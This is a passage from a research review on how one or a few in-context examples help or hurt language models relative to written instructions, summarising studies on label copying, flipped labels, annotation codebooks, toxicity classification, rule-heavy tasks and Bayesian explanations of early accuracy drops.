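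Yang and colleagues found the same lack of order when they screened 16 other models. P(copy) was 0.10 for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and 0.74 for INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion.

Other tests don't show a steady improvement with size either. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested how well instruction-tuned models follow very simple directions. In the Qwen family, three examples helped the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but not those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion. In Dwivedi and Soni's news test, one example helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and hurt a 70-billion-parameter one.

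Larger models can even be easier to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave models examples that taught a misleading rule and checked whether their answers fitted reality or the examples. Among Qwen3 base models, the larger ones were generally less resistant to the misleading examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent commercial model, gave the answer that fitted reality only 13.56% of the time. Yet Qwen3 is one of the families in which larger models copied less in the made-up-word test. The results are compatible because the tests measure different responses to an example.

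### How small models can both copy and ignore examples

An example pairs an input with an answer. A model can repeat the answer without learning the pairing. This explains how some studies can find that small models copy their examples while others find that they ignore them.

The second finding comes mainly from two 2023 studies. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of the examples, labelling positive film reviews "negative" and vice versa. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flipped labels would score well below 50%. With every label flipped, the average accuracy of the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models changed little and mostly kept to their priors.

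Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, similarly separated task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples help a model identify a task it has already learned, while in task learning, the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removing the instructions.

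Recognition hardly improved with model size. Given eight randomly labelled examples, even models with 350 million parameters scored 5 to 10 points above guessing. Learning improved a great deal with size, and it also improved with more examples in large models, though small models gained little from them. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones.

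Neither experiment could reveal much label copying. Wei and colleagues' prompts contained both labels equally often, so a model that copied the label of a random example would be right about half the time whether or not the labels were flipped. Copying could therefore pull its accuracy towards 50% but not below, and a small model could copy quite often and still appear to ignore the flip.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), small models repeated an answer that the examples had in common but did not adopt a new meaning for a label. The study tested base versions of OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. In one test, every example was a correctly solved equation with the same answer, such as 83, followed by an equation whose answer was 16. The 7-billion-parameter model had a strong tendency to repeat the examples'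 answer. Another test flipped the labels, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, and on IMDB film reviews small models consistently gave the answers they had learned in training.

The 32-billion-parameter model did better on both tests, but not reliably. In a version where the examples' answers counted upwards (1, 2, 3), it could either solve the next problem or continue the count. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The result of a single comparison between a small and a large model could therefore depend on when their developers stopped training.

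Small models have also become more likely to follow flipped labels since 2023. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on flipped labels. With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the original label for 37.4% of film reviews from SST-2, so it followed the flipped labels more often than not. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4%. Wei and colleagues had likewise found that instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. The Gemma models showed no clear trend with size, scoring 66.9% at 1 billion parameters, 81.6% at 4 billion and 63.0% at 12 billion.

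Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size can't override the usual meaning of labels, because the rate at which they did so was exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, and no answer can match both.

### A single example with the wrong label

In the same study, Krishna Kumar also tested prompts that combined an instruction stating the task with one randomly drawn example, across eight classification tasks. The scores leave out answers that weren't valid labels, so parse failures can't explain a drop. In the six models identified as instruction-tuned, one correctly labelled example lowered accuracy in 16 of 48 combinations of model and task, and raised it in the other 32. The losses were not concentrated in the small models. Gemma 3 lost accuracy on two of the eight tasks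 at both 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and on four at 4 billion.

Flipping the label of that one example made little difference. Averaged over all eight models and eight tasks, accuracy was only about 0.6 points lower than with the correct label. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, these were the average scores:

| Examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5% | – |
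| 1 | 72.7% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 52.8% |

This model therefore learned little about the link between inputs and labels from one example, but a lot from eight. This doesn't rule out label copying, because flipping a randomly chosen label doesn't change its chance of being right for the next input, at least when there are two equally common classes.

On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 67.6% with no examples to 33.6% with one. About two thirds of the pairs have the same meaning, so the model would score roughly 33.6% if it always answered "different". If it was copying the example's label, flipping that label should have changed most of its answers, but it still scored 33.5%. The example seems to have pushed the model towards one answer whatever label it carried, possibly by changing how the model interpreted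 the task.

An earlier study also found that a wrong example does little harm in classification. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks, each with a written definition and one example. Some versions used "delusive" examples, which had the right format but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, models trained on delusive examples did almost as well on new tasks as those trained on correct ones. Kung and Peng concluded that the models might mostly be learning the format and the set of possible answers. On classification tasks, guessing at random among the allowed labels scored 42.6%, about the same as a model with very little of this training.

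Delusive examples lowered scores when Kung and Peng used them in the test prompts, but most of the tasks with large losses involved analogies rather than classification. The example in an analogy task often has to show which relation to apply, so a wrong one removes information that the model needs. Classification tasks usually supply that information in the definition and the label names. The model was small by present standards and its training was simpler than that of current chat models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

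### A single example against a stated rule

A wrong label conflicts with a rule only indirectly, because the instruction may not state the rule in full. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Goworek and Dubossarsky set up a more direct conflict. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it meant another, then showed it a single sentence and asked it to complete a new one. They tested 870 word pairs.

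Suppose the rule is that "letter" means "mouse", and the model has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the rule alone raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. So the model could apply the rule. The effect of the added sentence depended on how it used the words:

| Added sentence | Effect on the answer |
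|---|---|
| Uses "letter" where "mouse" belongs, as the rule requires | Almost none |
| Uses "letter" in its ordinary sense | Weakened the rule |
| Uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense | Reversed the answer to "mouse" |
| Uses "mouse" where "letter" belongs | Reversed the answer to "mouse" |

A single sentence could therefore make the model stop following a rule it had just been following. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the sentence as evidence of what the rule means. Repetition may also contribute, since both sentences that reversed the answer contained the word the model went back to. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the added sentence had little effect when there was no rule.

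This is good evidence that one illustration can override an instruction in an instruction-tuned model, but it comes from only one model. The sentence also showed how a word is used and was not a labelled example, and it reversed the answer only when it conflicted with the rule. An example that correctly illustrates the rule is more like the sentence that had almost no effect.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested 13 recent models with a different kind of conflict. They told each model how to answer every question, for instance by always writing "USA". The conversation then contained 1 to 50 earlier replies, attributed to the model, that broke this instruction, for instance by writing "EU". Averaged over the different numbers of earlier replies, the share of answers that followed the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across the models.

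Size did not explain the differences. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Hermes-4 70B only 2%. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, had the lowest score of all, and Gemma-3 did worse with 27 billion parameters (8%) than with 12 billion (26%). Scores on a general test of scientific knowledge and reasoning did not predict the results either.

The effect of a single contrary reply is less clear. Camassa and Shiller write that nearly all the models still followed the instruction at high rates after one such reply. But in their summary of the results, the rate had fallen to 50% or below for four of the 13 models, including GPT-5.2.

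The models followed instructions more often when the answers were longer and more varied, such as translations or computer code. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller had three of the models classify each question as science or humanities. This required reading the question, but the answers were still single words, and the results were similar to those for fixed answers like "USA". The models followed the instruction much better when they wrote a few sentences about a fixed topic, which didn't require reading the question. Repeated short answers seem to have led the models to follow the pattern instead of the instruction, and classification prompts usually ask for such answers.

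## Experiments that vary the instructions and the example together

In the experiments above, the example conflicted with the instruction. Usually the two agree, and the example may add nothing to a rule the prompt already states. Tests that vary both suggest that examples help a great deal when the instructions give little detail, and usually much less when the instructions are thorough. In some models, examples cancel the benefit of stating the rule.

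### Four prompts instead of two

A factorial design tests every combination of two changes. For the urgent-message task, that means four prompts:

| | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | "Is this message urgent?" | The question and the stranded traveller's message, labelled "urgent" |
| Rule | The question and the 24-hour rule | The question, the rule and the labelled message |

The top row gives the example's effect without the rule, and the bottom row gives its effect with the rule. If the effect is large without the rule and close to zero with it, the example and the rule are substitutes, meaning they carry much the same information and either is enough alone. If the example helps more when the rule is present, the two are complements. Distinguishing these cases requires testing both rows.

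The rule and the example can also appear to substitute for each other simply because the rule alone brings the model close to the best score it can reach, leaving little room for any example to improve it.

### Codebooks from economics experiments

A codebook is the written guide researchers give human annotators. It usually contains background, a definition of each category and some worked examples. *Much Ado about Prompting* (August 2026) turned three codebooks into prompts and varied these parts separately. It used two large models, GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5 397B, and a smaller one from each family, GPT 5.4-nano and Qwen 3.5 9B.

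One task was to decide whether a player in an economic game had made a promise or was just talking. In the other two, the model rated how many steps ahead a player was thinking, first in a voting game and then in a set of coordination games. The codebooks supplied 21, 13 and 5 examples respectively, so the study never tested a single example. The shortest prompt described the categories in one line, while the full text ran to 1,000 words or more. These are GPT 5.4's accuracies in percent, with the third column calculated from the published differences:

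| Task | One line | Full text | One line and examples | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 74.2 | 89.8 | 88.2 |
| Voting game | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| Coordination games | 49.6 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |

In the voting game, the examples clearly substituted for instructions. They raised accuracy by 37.4 points when the prompt had only one line of instructions, but by 2.6 points (not significant) when it had the full text. The five examples were a poorer substitute in the coordination games, where the full text alone beat them by 10.9 points. The background sections also partly substituted for each other and for the category definitions. For example, an explanation of the theory helped most when the definitions were missing.

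For promises, by contrast, the full text added almost nothing, but the examples raised accuracy by 14 points even when the prompt included that text. "Promise" is an everyday word whose meaning the models had already learned, so the examples probably showed what the two human annotators counted as a promise. That seems hard to put into words, since the annotators often disagreed before they resolved their differences.

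The researchers note that adding examples to the full text helped more when the codebook supplied more of them per category. If that pattern held, adding one example to a complete codebook would help very little. But the pattern rests on three tasks that, as the researchers acknowledge, also differ in other ways.

They also report that extra information can hurt smaller models. This finding concerns background rather than examples. On the voting game, the two small models did best with full category definitions and little or no background. Adding the examples to the full text raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task:

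| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 74.2 → 88.2 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 81.0 → 81.7 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 64.3 → 72.0 | 70.2 → 78.3 | 68.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 66.2 → 86.7 | 83.0 → 83.6 | 74.6 → 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 63.3 → 78.5 | 70.8 → 82.8 | 64.4 → 68.2 |

Even the full text, including the background, helped the small models on the two strategy tasks, beating the one-line prompt by 16 to 26 points. The largest drop with the full text was in a large model, Qwen 3.5 397B, which fell from 70.5% to 66.2% on promises.

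In another test, the researchers padded the codebooks with further explanation or irrelevant text. GPT 5.4's accuracy did not change significantly. The smaller models' accuracy did, but mostly when the prompt had no examples, so in this test the examples made the smaller models less sensitive to padding.

In their summary, the researchers report that a full codebook with examples reaches 82–88% agreement with people across the four models, but that range describes only GPT 5.4. Across all four, the scores run from 68% to 88%. The researchers call their material a best case because the codebooks were unusually precise and the players wrote about a narrow set of topics. They scored the models only on messages that both annotators had labelled the same way.

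### Definitions and examples of toxic messages

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested all four combinations on a more ordinary task, detecting toxic or hateful messages. They ran nine instruction-tuned models on five datasets, each with its own definition of the category. The barest prompt only named the category. The others added the dataset's definition, four random examples balanced between the two classes, or both. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the datasets:

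| Model | Neither | Definition | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 80.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.0 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.0 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.8 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
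| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| Average | 80.3 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 81.6 |

On average, the definition and the examples were again substitutes. Either one raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and using both was no better than using the definition alone.

Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. The definition raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, and adding the examples removed the whole gain. With the examples in the prompt, including the definition made almost no difference. We would expect this if the examples displaced the rule. The model can't have been copying a majority label, because each class had two examples, but it could have been relying on the examples' content or on the last label.

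Mixtral and Mistral 7B also did slightly worse when the prompt included examples as well as the definition, while the other six models stayed level or gained up to 1.3 points. These changes are small, and some could be due to chance.

### How many errors a better prompt corrects

Casanova and colleagues also checked, message by message, whether a fuller prompt corrected the errors a model made with the barest one. On average, it corrected 34.8% of them. The rate varied with the model's stated confidence in its first answer, peaking at 51.8% when that confidence was 60–70% and falling to 20.8% when it was above 90%.

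The 34.8% figure appears to pool eight prompts per message, since the published error counts are all multiples of eight. At least three of those prompts must have used a definition from a different dataset, which the researchers included to test how models respond to the wrong rule. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the right definition and good examples.

It also leaves out the answers that were right to begin with. Correcting 34.8% of the errors would raise an accuracy of 80.3% by about 7 points if nothing else changed. No prompt raised the average by more than about 2 points, so the fuller prompts must also have turned many right answers wrong. Casanova and colleagues found that the models whose errors were easiest to correct were also the easiest to mislead.

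Model size was a poor predictor of the share of errors a prompt corrected. The rate was 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B and 37.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 31.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 8B still lost accuracy when the prompt included examples, despite its relatively high correction rate.

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix by changing the prompt. The datasets include one-word messages from game chats, such as "noob", whose meaning depends on a conversation the model can't see. People also disagree about what counts as toxic, and the study scored each model against one dataset's labels.

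### Instructions and examples chosen separately

A good instruction and a good example can work badly together when one was chosen without the other. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose many instructions for each task, then kept the one that scored best without examples. When they added examples to the chosen instructions, accuracy fell on a few of their 24 tasks, including one about finding rhymes. They suggested that this selection method had overfitted the instructions to prompts without examples.

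The models in that study are now old, and the explanation was a conjecture. But the same thing could easily happen to a user who refines an instruction and then adds an example, because the refined wording may work well only without the example.

Automatic selection of examples does not reliably prevent losses either. Casanova and colleagues also used DSPy, a tool that searches for examples to improve a prompt. The examples it selected lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 76.7% to 72.3% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 80.5% to 77.5%. When the prompt also contained the definition, the larger model scored 81.3%, but the smaller one scored only 73.5%.

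### One worked proof, with and without the rules

*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) varied a single example and a set of written rules together. The task was logical proof rather than classification. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a formal language for describing how categories relate, for example that every graduate is a student. Each problem gave the model a conclusion and a list of OWL statements, half of them irrelevant. The model had to pick out the statements it needed, simplify them and derive the conclusion step by step.

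Some prompts listed five rules of inference, such as "if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C". The researchers combined these with three options for the example: none, a standard two-step worked proof, or a nine-step version of the same proof that spelled out every step.

For Qwen3-32B on problems from SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, the detailed example improved every measure when the prompt had no rules, but could slightly lower accuracy when the prompt included them. The researchers think the longer prompt burdened the model and the rules already covered what the example's extra steps showed.

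Leaving out the example lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy substantially whether or not the prompt included the rules, so only the extra detail was redundant. The prompt described the required layout, but a worked proof also shows how to organize the argument, which a list of inference rules does not.

The size of that benefit is uncertain. The paper reports that the example raised the share of fully correct proofs from 3.82% to 61.95%, and says both figures count badly formatted answers as failures. But the second figure matches a result that excludes those answers. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 18%, still a large gain over 3.82%. Qwen3-32B followed the required format more often without the example, so the gain can't have come from better formatting.

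When both models saw the standard example, adding the rules raised Qwen3-32B's share of correct proofs from about 18% to 53%, while the share for OpenAI's o4-mini went from 79% to 78%. These figures are calculated from the published rates and count badly formatted answers as failures. The researchers suggest that o4-mini already knew the rules. Whether part of a prompt is redundant therefore depends on the model as well as on the rest of the prompt.

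### A search for examples worth adding

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, looked directly for examples that would improve a written definition. They studied qualities of writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and measured how well a model could convey each one in words. The test is a kind of guessing game:

1. A model labels texts "yes" or "no", using a prompt that describes the quality.
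2. A second player, which in the tests with examples was the same model, sees 30 of the labelled texts but not the prompt. It writes the rule that it thinks produced the labels.
3. The first model labels new texts using this reconstructed rule. The researchers compare the result with the labels it gives under the original prompt.

The score measures, in bits, how much one set of labels reveals about the other. It is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly and are evenly split between "yes" and "no". It doesn't compare either set with human judgements, so a model that consistently applied the wrong rule could still score well.

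In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues reported a search for useful examples for 236 of these qualities. They tested candidates in batches on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept an example only if it moved the small model's labels at least one percentage point closer to labels that two much larger models agreed on, and if it did no harm on a second set of texts. The search kept no examples for 131 of the qualities, one for 58, two for 36 and between three and five for the other 11.

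The selected examples barely improved the two larger models' results. The average score was 0.046 bits with the definition alone and 0.048 with the selected examples. If the labels were evenly split, both figures would correspond to about 63% agreement, with a difference of roughly 0.3 percentage points. On Llama 70B, 17 qualities appeared to improve by more than the usual noise, but the search had kept no example for eight of them. The prompts for those eight were identical in both conditions, so their gains were due to chance.

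Useful examples may still exist for the 131, because the search covered only a limited set of candidates, chosen by their effect on a small model. The search also provides little evidence about harm, since a rejected example is only one that didn't help enough.

A larger test on 449 qualities skipped the search and added four real texts to the definition, with the labels the model itself had given them. Scores rose by 0.005 to 0.007 bits for Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They fell slightly for the other four models, three of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

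Part of the gain came from correcting the models' bias toward answering "no". With only the definition, Llama 3.3 70B answered "no" to every test text for 121 of the 449 qualities. Adding the four examples cut that number to 92. Adding an example to a complete definition can therefore improve classification without clarifying the definition, by leading the model to use a label it was underusing.

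### An easy example for a hard problem

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested what one example adds when the rules are long and complicated. The prompts contained the actual regulations on airline baggage fees, US income tax and NBA player transactions. Each example was a solved problem from the easiest of three difficulty levels. Every prompt included the rules, so the study covers only the bottom row of the factorial design.

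On the airline problems, the example raised accuracy for all six models at all three difficulty levels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 2% to 32% on the easiest level and from 0% to 5% on the hardest. The rules specified each fee, but the example showed how to combine the fees into a total, a step models often got wrong.

The NBA problems are closer to classification, because the model has to decide whether a proposed set of transactions is allowed and, if not, identify the violation. There the example helped only at the level it came from. These averages over the six models are calculated from the published results:

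| Level | Accuracy | Relevant rules that the model used | Used rules that were relevant | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 42.5% → 52.3% | 44% → 54% | 63% → 63% | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 37.0% → 34.0% | 34% → 42% | 59% → 58% | 4 of 6 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26.0% → 19.8% | 31% → 39% | 61% → 61% | 5 of 6 |

The results only partly fit the explanation that the models copied content from the example by applying its rules to harder problems where they did not belong. With the example, the models used more of the relevant rules, and irrelevant rules made up about the same share of those they used. They must therefore have used more irrelevant rules in total, and one wrong rule can be enough to reverse a verdict. But rule use changed in the same way on the easiest level, where accuracy rose.

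Zhou and colleagues call the drop counterintuitive. The scores can't rule out that the models copied the example's verdict, which would also make them do worse on problems with a different answer. The hardest level has only 46 problems, so several of the drops there are only one or two answers. All six models are now well out of date.

### When an example still adds something

These experiments suggest that an example helps when it supplies something that the instructions leave out and the model doesn't already know. Short instructions leave out a lot, which fits the large gains from examples in annotation studies with short prompts. Detailed instructions can still leave out where annotators draw a line, how to combine several fees or how to lay out a proof. When nothing important is missing, an example adds little, but its topic, label and difficulty can still mislead the model.

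Results for small models conflict. Adding examples to the full text improved Qwen 3.5 9B's performance on all three codebook tasks, but examples erased the entire gain that Llama 3.1 8B had made from the definition of toxicity. The two models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Qwen is newer, and its examples came from the codebooks, whereas Llama was given more examples, drawn at random. Any of these differences could be responsible.

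The results also don't settle how much a first example matters in classification. The codebook and toxicity studies varied the rule and the examples together but never used just one example. The OWL study used one, but for proofs, and RuleArena never removed the rules. A direct test would run all four prompts on a classification task and repeat the one-example prompts with different examples.

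## Explanations from theory and from inside the model

The experiments described so far change a prompt and observe the model's answers. To explain the results, some researchers have worked out how an ideal statistical predictor would respond to examples, and others have looked for the parts of a model that repeat words from the prompt. The two approaches offer different explanations for a drop in accuracy after one example.

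### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model uses the prompt as evidence about which task to perform. They argued that training documents follow hidden patterns. Biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the pattern from the words so far. In the same way, it can infer from "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" that a nationality should follow "Marie Curie was".

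In this account, the model averages over all the tasks it might be facing:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

An example changes the last term by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each task's probability by the likelihood of the example, which is how probable the example would be if that task were the right one. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

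The urgent-message case shows how a correct example can do harm. The numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose that after reading the instruction, the model gives the 24-hour deadline rule a probability of 0.9 and the rule "travel means urgent" a probability of 0.1. It then sees the stranded traveller's message, labelled "urgent", followed by a second urgent example about an invoice due today:

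| | Deadline rule | "Travel means urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the instruction | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the traveller's message | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Probability after one example | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Likelihood of the invoice message | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Probability after two examples | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The traveller's message lowers the probability of the deadline rule from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.375. Both rules give the message the right label, but urgent messages can be about anything under the deadline rule, so a stranded traveller is a much less likely example than under the travel rule. The invoice message raises the probability of the deadline rule, because it could hardly be urgent under the travel rule.

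The probability that the model labels the request for hotel tips urgent therefore rises from 10% to 62.5% after one example, then falls to 4%. The answers after one example look like content copying, but the model has no tendency to copy, and they result from a reasonable inference based on a misleading coincidence.

The result depends on how strongly the instruction favours the deadline rule. The traveller's message favours the travel rule by 15 to 1, which is enough to overturn the instruction's odds of 9 to 1 for the deadline rule. If the instruction had given the deadline rule a probability of 0.99, one example would have lowered it only to 0.87, and the model would still have answered correctly. This could be one reason why a single example does less harm in models that follow instructions well.

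An ideal predictor whose probabilities matched the prompts people actually write would, on average, do at least as well with each added example. Under this account, if a model keeps doing worse with an added example across many draws of examples, its probabilities don't match the prompts it is given.

Xie and colleagues' main theorem shows that the error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows without limit, so it doesn't cover the effect of the first example. The theorem assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, that the task is one of those in the data, and that each example reveals more about the task than the prompt's unnatural form obscures. The form is unnatural because ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

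Xie and colleagues checked the theory by training small models on artificial documents. Accuracy usually rose with more examples and with longer ones. In one setting, with 12 hidden patterns and highly predictable text, models did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt interfered with the models' predictions at first. Unlike the travel rule, this explanation attributes the drop to the prompt's layout rather than the example's content. They didn't test it separately.

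### Errors that rise before they fall

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, proved that such a rise in errors, which they call early ascent, can come from choosing the wrong task. In their setup, each task is to predict a number as a linear function of an input, and the tasks seen in training fall into groups. One group might have inputs and slopes near +1, and another might have inputs and slopes near −1.

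Examples change how much weight the predictor gives to each group, and they also move its estimate of the function within each group towards the examples. If the groups are tight, the first effect dominates when there are few examples, and the predictor mostly retrieves a task it already knows. With many examples, the second effect dominates, and the predictor learns the new task.

Trouble arises because the inputs also count as evidence. Roughly, the predictor favours the group with the smallest mismatch:

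mismatch = (distance between inputs)² / 2σₓ² + (error in outputs) / 2σᵧ²

Here σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of inputs and outputs within a task. If inputs normally vary little within a task, the first term is large, and the model can favor a group whose inputs match the example even though its function is wrong. The travel topic of the urgent example could mislead a model in the same way.

Under the theorem, early ascent must occur if the groups are tight enough and relying entirely on the best-matching group gives a larger expected error than using no examples. The expected error then exceeds the zero-shot error for some number of examples.

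That number can be greater than one. In one case that Lin and Lee computed, the wrong group was still dominant with up to 32 examples, so adding a second example does not always restore performance. The proof also assumes a perfectly trained predictor and error-free examples, and it measures performance by squared error. Lin and Lee acknowledge that linear functions differ from real language tasks.

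They offer GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA as a real case, but they didn't test whether the change in prompt format could explain it instead. Their other example is a single exchange with GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. Instead of translating the second question, the model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. This fits the idea that the model retrieved the wrong task, but the prompt had no instruction to translate.

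A test with GPT-4 gives better evidence that one example can bring up a familiar task instead of teaching a new one. The examples showed an altered version of addition, and Lin and Lee scored the answers against both ordinary addition and the altered rule:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate by ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
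| Error rate by the altered rule | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

One example of an altered addition rule made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition but taught it almost nothing about the alteration. If the same happens in classification, one example of an unusual criterion could make a model more likely to use the everyday meaning of the label.

### Label frequency and prior knowledge

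He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, applied the Bayesian account to classification with two classes. Each class is a cloud of points around a centre. The predictor knows from training roughly where the centres lie, and it uses the examples to update both the centres and its estimate of how common each class is. For the urgent-message task, their result can be written as:

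odds of "urgent" = (urgent examples + 1) / (other examples + 1) × fit

"Fit" is how much better the new message matches the urgent class than the other class. The first factor is 1 without examples, 2 after one urgent example and 9 after eight. One example therefore doubles the odds of its own label, a mild form of label copying that changes the answer only in close calls. If the probability of "urgent" was 40% without the example, it rises to 57% and the answer changes. If it was 20%, it rises to 33% and the answer stays the same.

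The example also pulls the estimated centre of its class towards itself, which resembles content copying. The two effects can work against each other. To see how, suppose each message has a single urgency score. Urgent messages centre on +1 and others on −1, the two classes are equally common, and scores vary around each centre with a variance of 1. The predictor's prior for each centre is right on average and also has a variance of 1. He and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

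| Example | Model answers "urgent" above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.1% |
| A typical urgent message, score 1 | −0.62 | 79.8% |
| An extreme urgent message, score 3 | 0.14 | 83.9% |

The typical example is correct and representative, yet it lowers accuracy by about 4 points because its label leads the model to overestimate how common the urgent class is. The extreme example has the same label, but it also leads the model to overestimate the scores of urgent messages. These two errors nearly cancel, so accuracy can stay the same even when the model has both biases.

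The theorem about accuracy by He and colleagues requires many examples of both classes, so it doesn't cover a prompt with only one example. (The table uses their formula for the predictor's answers, which holds for any number of examples.) They also tested how label frequency affects two base models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, with 50 film reviews in the prompt. As the share of positive reviews rose, both models became more accurate on positive reviews and less accurate on negative ones.

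Their analysis also covers examples that contradict the model's prior. The prior outweighs these examples while their number is well below σ²/σ_M², where σ² is the variance within a class and σ_M² is the variance of the centres across training tasks. When σ_M² is small, the prior is strong and the model needs many examples to override it. In a simulation where the ratio was 1, a small model trained on artificial data reached about 87% accuracy after 20 examples that contradicted its prior.

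This makes the largest losses in Dwivedi and Soni's news test hard to explain. If a model has the exact distributions of two equally common classes and is right 90% of the time, doubling the odds it gives one label lowers its accuracy by only about 1 point. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B started near 90% and lost at least 15 points, so something other than label frequency must have affected them.

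He and colleagues also found a case where examples make a model less likely to predict their label. They trained a small model on artificial prompts in which exactly half the labels were positive. When they then gave it prompts with only positive examples, it confidently predicted "negative", which would bring the labels closer to an even split. They call this mean reversion. Ordinary training text doesn't have such an exact balance, so the effect may not occur in real language models. But it shows that a model's response to a single label depends on what it learned about sequences of labels in training.

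### Limits of the Bayesian account

Language models don't always behave like Bayesian predictors. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge from language models, cites evidence from the same year that they violate the martingale property. Under this property, a Bayesian predictor's current probability for an answer equals the average probability it expects to assign after seeing another example. If a model breaks this rule, examples systematically shift its predictions in a direction that the evidence doesn't justify.

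Another problem is that the formula from He and colleagues gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas order greatly affected GPT-3's performance in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Order can't matter with a single example, but the discrepancy suggests that the formula leaves out something about how models use prompts.

The theory also explains little about the effect of model size, because it assumes a perfectly trained predictor. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a 16-layer model used examples slightly better than a 12-layer one (85% against 81% accuracy) even though both predicted their training data equally well, and the researchers did not explain the difference.

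### Words that become more likely once seen

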